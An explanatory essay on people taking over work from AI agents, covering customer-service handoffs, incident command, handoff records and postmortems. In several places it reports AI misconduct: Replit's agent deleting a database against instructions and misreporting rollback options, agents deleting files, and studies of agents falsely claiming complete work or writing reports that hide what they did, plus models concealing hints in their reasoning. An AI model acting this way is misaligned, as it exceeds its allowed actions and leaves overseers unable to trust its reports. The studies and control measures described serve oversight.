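| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
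| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

For these lengths, the study read the results of a logarithmic model directly as percentages. An exact conversion would make the frustrated chats about 50 per cent longer and the chats without a takeover about 48 per cent shorter. The lengths also cover the whole conversation, including the customer's time with the agent, so they don't measure how long the worker spent on it.

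Workers could evidently help customers whose problems were just too difficult for the agent, but they did much worse with customers who were already angry. In those chats they replied more slowly, sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions than after other takeovers, although they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought the conversation could no longer be saved. The frustration alerts tended to come late, after a lot of unproductive back-and-forth.

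Pay may have contributed. Alibaba paid for ordinary chats by volume, multiplied by a quality bonus, but paid for the agent's chats by volume alone. A worker who won back a furious customer apparently earned no more than one who just closed the chat. This made the most difficult conversations the least rewarding, but it can't by itself explain why workers tried harder after technical failures, since those chats paid the same.

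The 0.93-point fall in ratings from angry customers probably overstates the damage that the agent did. Alibaba randomized which workers were in each group, but not which customers became frustrated. Some of those customers would have lost their temper with a human too, and Wang and colleagues compared them with customers who had similar problems and histories but weren't necessarily angry.

The experiment also found that workers with the agent gave more attention to the customers they served entirely themselves, and switched away from those chats less often. Those chats became 1.8 per cent shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. The gains were small, but these chats made up 94 per cent of the total. Chats overall became 3.2 per cent shorter, with no significant change in ratings or in how many customers came back.

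The experiment shows that a conversation inherited from a struggling agent can be harder than a fresh one, but it doesn't show that the workers' whole day got harder. The agent took only a small part of the work, and the mix of problems hardly changed. Wang and colleagues did not measure stress, but they warn that employees who only took over from agents would face frustrated customers continuously, and might become exhausted and lose their knowledge of ordinary cases. This prediction is plausible but has not yet been tested.

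Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 staff at one power company's call centre in China, where an assistant transcribes calls, fills in forms and tries to detect customers' emotions. The staff answered the calls themselves rather than taking over from a bot. They liked having less to type and remember. When one man's headset failed and he couldn't hear the customer, he continued the call by reading the live transcript.

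But the assistant also created work for staff, who had to correct addresses and trim long-winded summaries. One said she might have been faster typing the text herself. The emotion detector mislabeled loud voices as bad-tempered, so most people ignored it. Another worker described heated calls of more than half an hour in which the transcript stopped after 10 or 15 minutes. An incomplete transcript is a serious problem for anyone who must later defend what happened, because long, angry calls are the most likely to lead to a complaint. Qin and colleagues, some of whom work for the power company, could not tell whether the assistant had increased or reduced the psychological burden overall.

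### Does the blame land on support staff?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes automated systems in which a person with limited control over a failure takes the blame for it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In these automated systems, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation instead.

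One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this account left out the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had tolerated clogged filters for weeks.

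Her term doesn't fit the three company cases very well. Air Canada tried to shift responsibility to the chatbot and the customer, not to its staff, and the tribunal held the airline responsible. Nothing in the decision suggests that the representative who admitted the error suffered for it. At Cursor, critics blamed the bot and the company, and a cofounder answered them. Commonwealth Bank harmed 45 staff, who spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs, but nobody held them responsible for the bank's forecast.

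Public cases are likely to look like this because a dispute that reaches a tribunal or a newspaper has become a dispute with the company. Most complaints never get that far, and in those the customer gets angry at whoever picks up the phone. Unlike a plant operator, a support worker also arrives after the mistake. It is hard to blame him for the agent's decision, but easy to blame him for being slow, evasive or unhelpful about it, particularly if he lacked the information to help.

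Alibaba's supervisors more closely resemble Elish's operators. Each was responsible for completing the agent's chats while typically handling about three conversations at once, and a customer who gave a low score at the end could not divide it between the agent and the worker. If those scores had reduced workers' bonuses, workers would have lost money because of the agent's failures. Alibaba's pay rule for the agent's chats seems to have prevented that, but it also removed a reason to try hard. An employer that wants to protect workers and still reward effort could pay them for the time they spend rescuing a chat and judge only what they did after taking over.

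### What the refund agent's defender needs

Suppose one of the 150 customers with a valid claim calls the retailer the next morning. The support worker first needs to know the rule the agent applied, in words specific enough to compare with the real policy. "Not eligible under our current policy" doesn't help him, because the rule behind it could be as fictitious as Cursor's device limit. If he can see, for example, that the agent refused the claim because the original packaging was missing, he can check the policy and find no such condition.

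The support worker also needs the facts the agent used about the customer, such as the purchase date and her reason for the return. She can check these with him on the phone. If the rule was right but the date was wrong, the mistake may affect only her, and he can correct it during the call. If the rule was wrong, other customers have the same problem, and he should tell the operations staff straight away. In some places she may have a legal right to an explanation, but he needs these facts even where she doesn't. He needs them just as much when the agent was right, because without them he can't defend a correct refusal.

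Once the support worker knows the refusal was wrong, he needs the authority to correct it. At $60 each, the 150 valid claims come to $9,000, which the retailer owes anyway. Letting support staff approve any claim that the policy plainly covers would therefore cost the retailer little and save 150 referrals to a manager. He also needs the authority to remove the flag that the agent put on the customer's record. If he sends the money but leaves the flag, other software may read it and refuse her again next month.

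Finally, the support worker needs permission to admit the error before anyone knows its cause. He can say "We refused your claim by mistake, and I've now approved it" without explaining why the agent got it wrong. A manager may worry that a customer will use the admission against the company. In Moffatt's case, the representative's admission appears among the facts, but Rivers based his reasoning on the chatbot's answer and the airline's failure to justify it. The refund agent's mistake is already in writing, in an email to every customer it refused. The manager's targets are probably a bigger obstacle. If the retailer judges support staff on calls per hour, it should exclude these calls. Otherwise, a worker who corrects the mistake will look worse than one who reads out the agent's refusal and hangs up.

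## What does incident practice require when responsibility changes hands?

Hospitals, emergency services and companies that run large websites have rules for safely handing an unfinished emergency from one person to another. These rules depend on the outgoing person knowing that something is wrong, staying long enough to explain it, and then stopping work on it. The retailer's on-call engineer can't count on any of that. The refund agent noticed no problem, can't give a reliable account of what it did overnight, and may still be sending money when she starts repairing the records.

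### How people hand over an emergency

Google's *Managing Incidents*, another chapter of the company's operations handbook, puts one person in command of each incident. This incident commander keeps track of the whole situation, assigns the work, and keeps every role they haven't delegated. Only the operations team changes the system. The chapter gives an invented example of an incident handled without these rules. Mary, the on-call engineer, is struggling with a failing service when Malcolm, whom a colleague has phoned for ideas, makes a well-meant change without telling her. The servers restart with his change and crash.

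At the end of the day, the outgoing incident commander briefs a successor by phone or video, says "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the successor firmly accepts. Everyone else working on the incident then hears who is in charge. The successor also inherits a shared document that the responders have updated throughout the incident.

Google modelled this on the Incident Command System, which US emergency services use. FEMA's *Transfer of Command*, a training lesson from the federal emergency agency, covers the change of commander, and a handout also called *Transfer of Command* breaks it into five steps:

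1. The incoming commander assesses the situation, if possible together with the current one.
2. The current commander gives a briefing, face to face if possible, on what has happened, the priorities, the plan, who is doing what, any constraints and how the incident could develop.
3. The incoming commander chooses the right time to take over.
4. Headquarters and everyone at the incident receive notice of the change.
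5. The new commander may give the old one another job, which keeps first-hand knowledge at the scene.

A standard form, ICS 201, supports the briefing with a written record of objectives, current actions and resources, and space for a sketch map. FEMA adds that command doesn't change just because someone more qualified arrives.

Hospital doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. One method for doing this, I-PASS, is named after the initials of its five parts. The outgoing doctor gives the illness severity, a patient summary, an action list of what remains to be done, and situation awareness and contingency plans, which cover what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then gives a synthesis by repeating the main points back.

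### Does a structured handoff reduce harm?

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) reports a test of I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent the next six months introducing the programme, and then counted again in the same calendar months as the first count. Two doctors who did not know which period an incident came from decided whether it was an error and whether it had caused harm.

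Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by errors, fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. The spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

All nine hospitals adopted the programme, so the trial had no comparison group, and something else that changed over the same period could account for part of the fall. I-PASS is the more likely cause, because injuries that nobody could have prevented stayed at about the same rate and the handoffs became more complete. But errors fell significantly at only six hospitals, and medication errors, the largest category, barely changed. The programme also included workshops, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a poster campaign, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the five headings.

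Later evidence is weaker. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), concludes with moderate confidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. Almost all the favourable results come from I-PASS's developers. Neither of the two randomised trials found a significant effect on patients' outcomes, though many of the outcomes they measured, such as length of stay, would rarely change with a better handoff. A team that has its agent fill in the five headings shouldn't expect 30 per cent less harm, particularly if the team skips the training.

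Other high-risk workplaces hand off work without using every part of I-PASS. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, looked for 21 handoff techniques in observations from space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, a US railway dispatch centre and Toronto's ambulance dispatch centre. They found 19 of them in at least one setting, but never saw people repeat the information back or cover topics in a fixed order. They did not test whether any technique worked, and the original observers had collected the data for other purposes.

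These workplaces made it obvious who was in charge. An incoming nuclear operator took over the outgoing operator's seat, and an ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in a headset before the other person had handed over. Staff also postponed the handover if something critical was under way. In one exceptional case at mission control, the outgoing shift kept responsibility for several hours because nobody had diagnosed a fault in a power unit.

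| Rule | Google | Incident Command System | I-PASS | Workplaces observed by Patterson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person in charge | Successor accepts command aloud | Time of transfer announced to everyone | Not one of the five headings | Successor takes the seat or headset |
| Present condition | Live incident document | Joint assessment, then briefing | Illness severity and patient summary | Successor checks displays and recent logs |
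| Unfinished work and open questions | List of bugs and of changes to reverse later | Current plan, resources on order, concerns | Action list | Handwritten notes left at the desk |
| Contingency plans | Not specified | How the incident could develop | What to do if a foreseeable problem occurs | Routine only at mission control |
| Confirmation by the receiver | Firm acknowledgement | Successor chooses when to take over | Receiver repeats the main points | Questions, but no repeating back |

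### What changes when an agent hands over

An agent can't own an incident in the sense these procedures intend, because nobody can phone it next week or hold it to a promise. The deploying team therefore has to name a person as the owner before the agent starts. Google's default can then apply, and that person keeps the job until they hand it over. If the retailer's returns manager launched the refund agent, she is responsible for its mistakes at seven in the morning until somebody else agrees to take them on, even if an operations engineer carries the pager.

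Ordinary alerting software can undermine this arrangement. When the person on call acknowledges an alert, the software stops trying to reach anyone else. *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that the acknowledgement means the incident now has an owner who will see it through. If an agent acknowledges the alert, the calls stop even though no person has taken responsibility for the incident. A safer system would let the agent mark an alert as under investigation while the timer for calling a person keeps running.

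The practice of stating the present condition at handover also suits agents, since software can record every action as it happens. But a complete log makes a poor briefing. Patterson and colleagues recommended automated logs only as a supplement to conversation, because the logs of the time could not highlight significant changes or unexpected events. A modern model could pick these out, but the refund agent would have reported that it had correctly closed 550 claims that night. The engineer should therefore check the payment system and the customer records herself, as incoming staff in all four workplaces checked the state of whatever they were about to control.

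The refund agent would have listed no open questions, because it had misread the policy without detecting the error. The deploying team therefore has to write contingency plans before the run. One might be "If refunds by midnight exceed twice the usual number, stop and call the returns manager." This would work even if the agent detected no error, as long as separate software counts the refunds.

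An engineer taking over from an agent also needs to check its claims differently than she would a person's. In earlier research at mission control, Patterson and Woods counted 75 questions during 16 handoffs, eight of which tried to catch errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" A person who hears that question may remember a doubt, but an agent may only restate its mistake. The engineer would do better to ask the agent which log entry or policy clause supports the claim, and then read it herself. Someone still has to accept the job, and the harness can keep the agent paused until a named person does.

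### Should an agent be the first to respond?

Companies are starting to use agents to deal with problems the agents did not cause, so an engineer may inherit both the original fault and an agent's attempts to fix it.

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that on-call work is organised around scarce human attention. Companies set alerts to go off only for fairly serious problems, because each alert may wake someone up. An agent doesn't need sleep, so it could examine thousands of weak signals, investigate several explanations at once, and either fix the problem or write a correction for an engineer to approve. It would call a person only when it was stuck, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a product based on this idea, but he suggests a simple way to test it. A team gives an agent read-only access to its monitoring data, has it diagnose the noisiest alert for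 two weeks, and counts how often an engineer reaches a conclusion the agent missed. That would be a fair test of diagnosis, though it wouldn't show what happens when an agent acts on a wrong diagnosis.

Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but he worries about complicated ones in which an agent fails to detect that it is stuck, tries a repair and makes matters worse. People then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did about it. They may even have to fight agents that keep attempting unsuccessful repairs. Hochstein expects better models to behave in more complex ways, which would make them harder to predict, whereas people know roughly what a colleague will do.

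Their disagreement is essentially about whether an agent can recognize an incident it can't handle. Neither offers data on this, and both could be right about different incidents. Suppose a team gets 100 alerts a month and spends half an hour on each. An agent that resolves 95 of them saves 47.5 hours. If it turns one of the others into an outage that takes three engineers ten hours each to repair, the team still saves 17.5 hours, but the customers affected by the outage get little benefit from that time.

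Research on older kinds of automation gives Hochstein some support. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) studied automation's role in software incidents. She runs the VOID, a public collection of incident reports, and was responding to what her conference abstract describes as the growing portrayal of automation as a panacea. According to Techstrong TV's summary, the report's main message is that automation can make problems worse. When automation quietly fixes a fault, there is usually no incident to report, so this doesn't mean that automation does more harm than good.

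### Why taking over is difficult

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why it is difficult for a human operator to take over from a computer that normally controls an industrial plant. The operator takes over when something goes wrong, and the fault is probably unusual. The operator therefore needs more skill than average, but has had less practice because the computer does the routine work.

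Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must step in at once lacks that current picture of the plant and has to act on minimal information. An engineer who joins an incident after an agent's third failed repair is in much the same position, and the agent may have changed the system faster than she can read about the changes.

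Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. An agent that restarts a server whenever its memory fills up could keep a website running for weeks while the memory leak gets worse. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. For an agent that responds to incidents, that could mean telling a person about every repeated repair, including the successful ones.

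She recommended practice on the real controls during each shift or, if that wasn't possible, on a simulator. Google's engineers have moved away from part of this advice. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues about Google's use of AI in operations, calls it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work, and says engineers should design the limits on agents instead. The older handbook warned that people soon lose their skill at managing incidents without regular use, and recommended role-playing past incidents. Engineers can probably forget the commands for a routine restart, but they still need to know how the service behaves because Google sends them the incidents that its agent can't solve.

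### What Google and Anthropic engineers report

Google's agent, AI Operator, responds first to some of the company's alerts. It can fix minor incidents by itself but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. If it can't find the cause, or the situation is outside its limits, it calls a person and posts its whole investigation to the company's incident system. This is close to what Tane proposes. But if a repair doesn't clear the alert, AI Operator investigates again and plans another repair, which is how Hochstein's bad incident would begin. Google's safeguards include rate limits and automatic cut-offs for runaway loops.

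Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't report how often it made one worse. The gains they measured come from tools that inform people. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers a suggested cause cut the average time to contain an incident by 10 per cent. Dashboards that gather the relevant evidence were associated with a cut of about 44 per cent for the incidents they supported. These results are good reasons to let AI investigate, but they provide little evidence on whether to let it make the repairs.

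Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar strength. An engineer recalls a colleague messaging him at 10pm that about 44 automated tests had stopped running. He asked Claude, which found that they had disappeared when somebody turned on a feature setting that morning. In the past, he would have spent an hour investigating and fixing the problem himself. The tests check new code before release, so a wrong answer would mostly have wasted engineers' time.

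In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) rates language models as superhuman at reading logs but says they still confuse correlation with causation when looking for a root cause. This weakness matters much more once an agent can act. If a website slows down ten minutes after a software update, an agent may remove the update when the real cause was a surge in traffic. The site is still slow, and the engineer who takes over must also work out whether removing the update broke anything.

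Some vendors want to go further. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that NeuBird launched a product in December that makes its agent the incident commander and brings people in when their judgement is needed. An agent may well be good at the clerical side of command, such as keeping the incident document up to date. But if the agent also decides when to involve a person, nobody may be in a position to notice when it waits too long.

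### Stopping the agent before repair begins

Responders can't follow Google's rule that only one team changes the system while an agent is still changing it. Under FEMA's principle, an expert's arrival doesn't remove the previous commander. An engineer's arrival doesn't stop an agent either, so somebody has to stop it deliberately.

A reliable way to stop an agent has to work outside the model, by blocking its tools or withdrawing its credentials, because the agent may not obey an instruction to stop. Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database after he had told it to make no further changes. At Google, agents send proposed changes through a separate control system. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a "Red Button" in that system that lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw agents' permission to act without approval across the company.

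Google also gives agents their own identities, separate from those of staff, so engineers can cut off an agent without cutting off anyone else. Suppose the refund agent instead shares a login with the support team's refund screen. If the engineer disables that login, she stops the wrong payments, but support staff can no longer pay the 150 customers who are owed money.

Once the person taking over has blocked new actions, she needs to find out what is already on its way. The agent may have started other agents, queued emails for the morning or submitted payments that the bank hasn't processed yet. A scheduler may be due to launch the same agent again at eleven tonight. She should watch the logs until she is sure that nothing new is appearing, and save the agent's working record before anyone closes its session, since Google's handbook lists preserving evidence alongside restoring service.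 She can then announce that the agent has stopped, that she is in charge, and that nobody may restart it without her agreement. With read-only access, the agent could still help her search the logs, much as a new incident commander may give the old one another job.

Stopping an agent is not always safe. Bainbridge distinguished processes that an operator can shut down from those, such as an aircraft in flight, that somebody has to keep stable. The refund agent can be shut down because unpaid claims can wait until Monday. An agent that adds servers as traffic rises is more like the aircraft. If the engineer stops it just before a busy evening, the website may fail. The deploying team needs to decide in advance what will replace such an agent, perhaps a fixed number of servers large enough for the busiest hour, and the on-call engineer needs to be able to switch to it without the team's help.

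### The postmortem when an agent took part

In a blameless postmortem, reviewers assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew, and look for what made the mistake possible. They do this mainly because people who expect punishment hide information. Hochstein says he has no idea how people will respond to the agents' role in the kind of incident he predicts.

An incident review still needs to protect the people who wrote an agent's instructions, granted its permissions or approved its actions from blame, even though the agent itself needs no such protection. "The agent did it" is no better an explanation than "human error". As with the Kiro outage at Amazon, the review has to cover both the agent's choice and the permissions that allowed it.

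The retailer's reviewers would need to establish which version of the policy the agent read, why it could pay 400 claims without approval, and why nobody noticed before morning. They should also time the response, including how long the engineer took to find the off switch and to learn which actions she could reverse. If the agent tried to repair something, they have to distinguish the damage caused by the original fault, by the agent's repair attempts and by later human repairs. This is much easier if the logs show which of the three caused each change.

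Reviewers can also rerun the same night on a test copy of the agent, which they can't do with a person. One rerun proves little, because a model can respond differently each time. If the agent misreads the policy in one run out of ten, there is a 12 per cent chance that even 20 independent reruns will all look fine. The team should also check that the supplier hasn't changed the model since the incident.

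Google has automated part of the review. A second model compares AI Operator's work with what human experts would have done, and after one failure it wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent. That should speed up corrections to the agent's reasoning, but it won't reveal that the agent had too much access or that the off switch was hard to find. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also insist on separating the AI that writes code from the AI that tests it, so that one doesn't pass its mistakes to the other. For the same reason, the refund agent shouldn't write the account of what it did that night.

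According to Google's *Incident Management Guide*, teams should agree with stakeholders on deadlines for the follow-up work, which then competes with new features for the team's time. In the refund case, the stakeholders include the support staff and the payment company. The deploying team might consider the matter closed once the agent reads the policy correctly. But the support staff reopened 150 claims one at a time, so they would probably ask for a way to reopen them all at once.

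## What should an agent leave for the person who takes over?

The engineer who takes over from the refund agent needs to know what it did, what state the work is in, what nobody has checked and what she has to decide. A handoff record gives her this in about a page. She could work out most of it from the logs, but that might take a day.

An agent may not detect its own mistakes, so the software around it should produce a record after every run that changes something, even when the run seems to have gone well.

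### What belongs in the record

The record needs nine entries:

1. The request and who authorised it. This includes the exact instruction, the person who approved it and the version of any policy the agent had to apply. A login name shows only what the agent was able to do.
2. The actions taken, each with a time and a target. "Issued 400 refunds" is a useful summary, but nobody can reverse a refund without its payment number.
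3. The present state of every system the agent changed, with the time at which somebody or something last checked it.
4. Actions still pending, such as queued emails, scheduled runs and any other agents that this one started.
5. Parties already told. They may have acted on what they heard, and any correction has to reach the same people.
6. What can be undone, and until when. The deploying team has to work this out before the run, and a deadline is more useful than the word "reversible".
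7. Unknowns, including anything that nobody has checked.
8. The decision needed, who has the authority to make it, and by what time.
9. A named owner with a phone number. A team mailbox can't accept responsibility.

Shi and DiFranzo propose a similar list of seven questions for any action with serious consequences. Their list omits pending work and who has already been told, which matter a great deal in the first hour. But it does include two things an auditor would want to know: who independently checked the action and how an affected person can challenge it.

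The record should state the decision the next person has to make, which teams may leave out because it seems obvious to whoever writes the record. tianpan.co's *The Escalation Protocol* gives an example of how to write it. A customer wants an exception to a 30-day return policy, the policy is unclear about subscriptions, and the worker must either refuse or approve the exception and document it. The blog puts the worker's preparation time at 30 seconds with a structured handoff and 15 minutes with a raw chat transcript. It doesn't explain where those figures come from, so they are best read as a guess that the structured handoff is much faster.

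### The refund agent's record

The operations version below has two columns because people learn about the error only after the run. Software could fill in the first column at the end of the night, and the engineer adds the second as she works. The example assumes the deploying team prepared well, and a real record would give people's names.

| Entry | When the run ended, 04:10 | Added by 07:45 |
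|---|---|---|
| Request and authority | "Decide all open refund claims under the new returns policy." Returns manager approved the run on Tuesday at 17:20. | No change |
| Actions taken | 400 refunds of $60, 150 refusals, 550 emails and 550 account flags, 23:00 to 04:10. List of claim and payment numbers attached. | Nobody asked for the flags. |
| Present state | Agent idle. Payment company has accepted all 400 refunds. Flags are live. | Engineer withdrew the agent's login at 07:05. No new actions since. |
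| Still pending | Survey email to all 550 customers at 10:00. Next run at 23:00. | Engineer cancelled both at 07:10. |
| Already told | 550 customers, by email | Head of support, 07:15. Payment company, 07:30. |
| What can be undone, until when | Flags: yes, old values available for 14 days. Emails: no, staff can only send a correction. Refunds: only through the payment company. | Payment company will try to stop refunds that have not reached a bank, if the retailer asks by 12:00. |
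| Unknown | Nobody has compared a decision with the new policy. | The first 20 decisions checked were all wrong. 530 remain. Other software may have acted on the flags. |
| Decision needed | None | Whether to stop or recover up to $24,000. Finance director, by 11:30. |
| Owner | Returns manager | On-call engineer, who accepted at 07:05 |

The most valuable entry in the first column is probably the note that nobody had compared a decision with the new policy. The agent could not have supplied it. But the deploying team could have required a person to check a sample of decisions after every policy change, and the software could then have reported that nobody had done so. Someone who read that at half past four might have looked at a few claims before any customer called.

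A support worker needs much less. When one of the 150 customers with a valid claim calls, he could see this:

> The agent refused claim 30417 at 01:12 and gave the reason "original packaging missing". The policy has no such condition, so the refusal was wrong. The only email we have sent the customer is the refusal. You can approve the $60 and remove the flag from her account yourself. The payment takes three working days. The returns manager can answer questions on extension 212.

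The note about a customer who received $60 by mistake would be even shorter. In it, the agent would tell the person taking over not to ask for the money back or promise that she can keep it, because the finance director will decide by 11:30.

The support note omits the other 549 customers and all the tool calls, but it has the same claim number as the engineer's list. Shi and DiFranzo recommend connecting every role's view to one action identifier, so that a later explanation stays tied to the event it describes. The shared number also saves time, because if the support worker finds something odd about claim 30417, the engineer can look up exactly what the agent did to it.

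### Why the software should write the log

Most of these entries should come from an action log, in which the harness, not the model, records each tool call and its result. When the refund agent requests a $60 payment, the harness records the time, tool, inputs and login, then runs the call and records the payment number that comes back. The model can't leave a call out of the log, because every call goes through the harness.

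An agent's closing message can be wrong about what happened or what is possible, because the model generates it as new text from whatever is in its context. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need such a log to include everything that went into the model, including its instructions and any web pages or documents it read. They also want the model's written reasoning, its actions, the time of each step and the exact version of the system. For each tool, they recommend recording any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use. For a shopping agent, that state could be the contents of the basket.

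Even a good log has gaps. It may record only a single command when an agent runs a script that changes 400 records. Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent's browser snapshots may not show whether somebody agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. Even if the log shows that a payment company accepted an instruction, the money may not have arrived. The agent should therefore check the payment system and the customer records again before writing the entry for the present state.

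The refund agent's work is also spread over several logs, since the email system and the customer database each keep their own. Tracing standards help people match the entries. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, gives each job an identifier that every system involved can add to its log entries. If both of the retailer's systems store the identifier of that night's run, the engineer can find all 550 emails and all 550 unrequested flags with one search. The payment company is unlikely to open its logs to her, so she has to rely on payment numbers there.

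The deploying team should keep the log where the agent has no write permission, because agents have deleted many files they were supposed to leave alone.

### How accurate are agents' reports of their own work?

A busy engineer may read the agent's summary first even when a complete log is available, so the summary's accuracy matters. Several studies from autumn 2026 measured how accurate coding agents' summaries are, and the results are not encouraging.

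In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models long but feasible reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review. The files always fitted in the model's context window, and a file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs.

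An incomplete review does limited harm if the agent admits the gap, but in 80.4 per cent of incomplete runs the agent didn't. Agents falsely claimed to have read everything in 52.8 per cent of incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5 per cent. Across the whole experiment, more than half of all reports were misleading about what the agent had read. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna, and within the Claude and GPT families the more capable models were no more honest.

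Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had read at least part of every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but anyone who read their reports knew that the rest still needed review. Their work could therefore be safer to take over than a review that missed fewer defects but was falsely reported as complete.

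These rates don't apply to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse.

The figure is lower in ordinary use, but still high. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents did. It found that 37.24 per cent of the reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. It separately examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and 69.3 per cent of these overstated how far the work had succeeded.

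Many false claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place, and the person who asked for it had received nothing. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had been run on the previous version. An engineer who checked only the test results or the service's health would have believed both reports.

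A false report also takes time to sort out. In the typical case that Yang and colleagues traced, the user sent three more messages, and the agent spent five to six minutes responding and running tools. Some cases took far longer, and the average was 12.71 minutes. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking.

Users of agents describe the same problem in public. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failed delegation, counts 679 cases, or 10.3 per cent of its sample, in which an agent gave a false account of its actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unfinished but reported it as finished. People post only about failures they notice, so this figure can't show how often agents misreport their actions.

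Reports also leave things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents' closing messages mentioned only 9.4 per cent of their actions. Leaving actions out can be reasonable, since the typical session had 59 of them and a report that listed them all would be as long as the log. More troublingly, the further agents departed from their stated plan, the more their reports tended to resemble the plan instead of what they had done. The measure is crude, because a typical report contained only four claims. If the pattern holds, it is bad for downstream people, who are most likely to get involved when an agent has done something unexpected.

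Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same public collection of coding sessions as Yang and colleagues, so their results don't independently confirm each other. The developers in it had agreed to publish their logs. None of this research covers agents that issue refunds or change bookings, where users have fewer ways to check the result than a programmer does. Those agents could be more accurate, since their tasks are often shorter, but that would need testing.

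Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent's claim of success should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains unchecked. The refund agent would then replace "All refund claims processed" with "The payment company accepted 400 refunds between 23:00 and 04:10. Nobody has checked the decisions against the new policy." Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether people make better decisions with such reports.

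In a test, a program that uses a second model to compare each report with the log caught 87 per cent of the unsupported claims, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60 per cent when simply asked to look for false claims. A team deploying an agent could run a check like this before anyone reads the report, but it would miss about one unsupported claim in eight.

### Can an agent explain why it acted?

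After the deletion, PocketOS's agent wrote what many people called a confession, but it did so in answer to a question, so the text is not evidence of what caused the deletion.

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts, looks more promising but can omit what influenced the model's answer. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the model uses the hint and whether its reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that used a hint in their answers while denying that they had seen one.

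*Lie to Me* (2026), however, describes a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though it tested only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A long calculation in the log is therefore probably a better guide to what went wrong than the agent's later apology.

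An engineer can test the agent's explanation. If a refund agent's stated reason for refusing a claim was missing packaging, she can run the same claim several times on a test copy of the agent, with the packaging included. If the copy still refuses, the missing packaging was not the whole reason.

The support worker has an easier job, because he doesn't need to know what happened inside the model. He only needs the reason the agent recorded when it refused the claim, which he can check against the policy.

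### The Kiro team's triage agent

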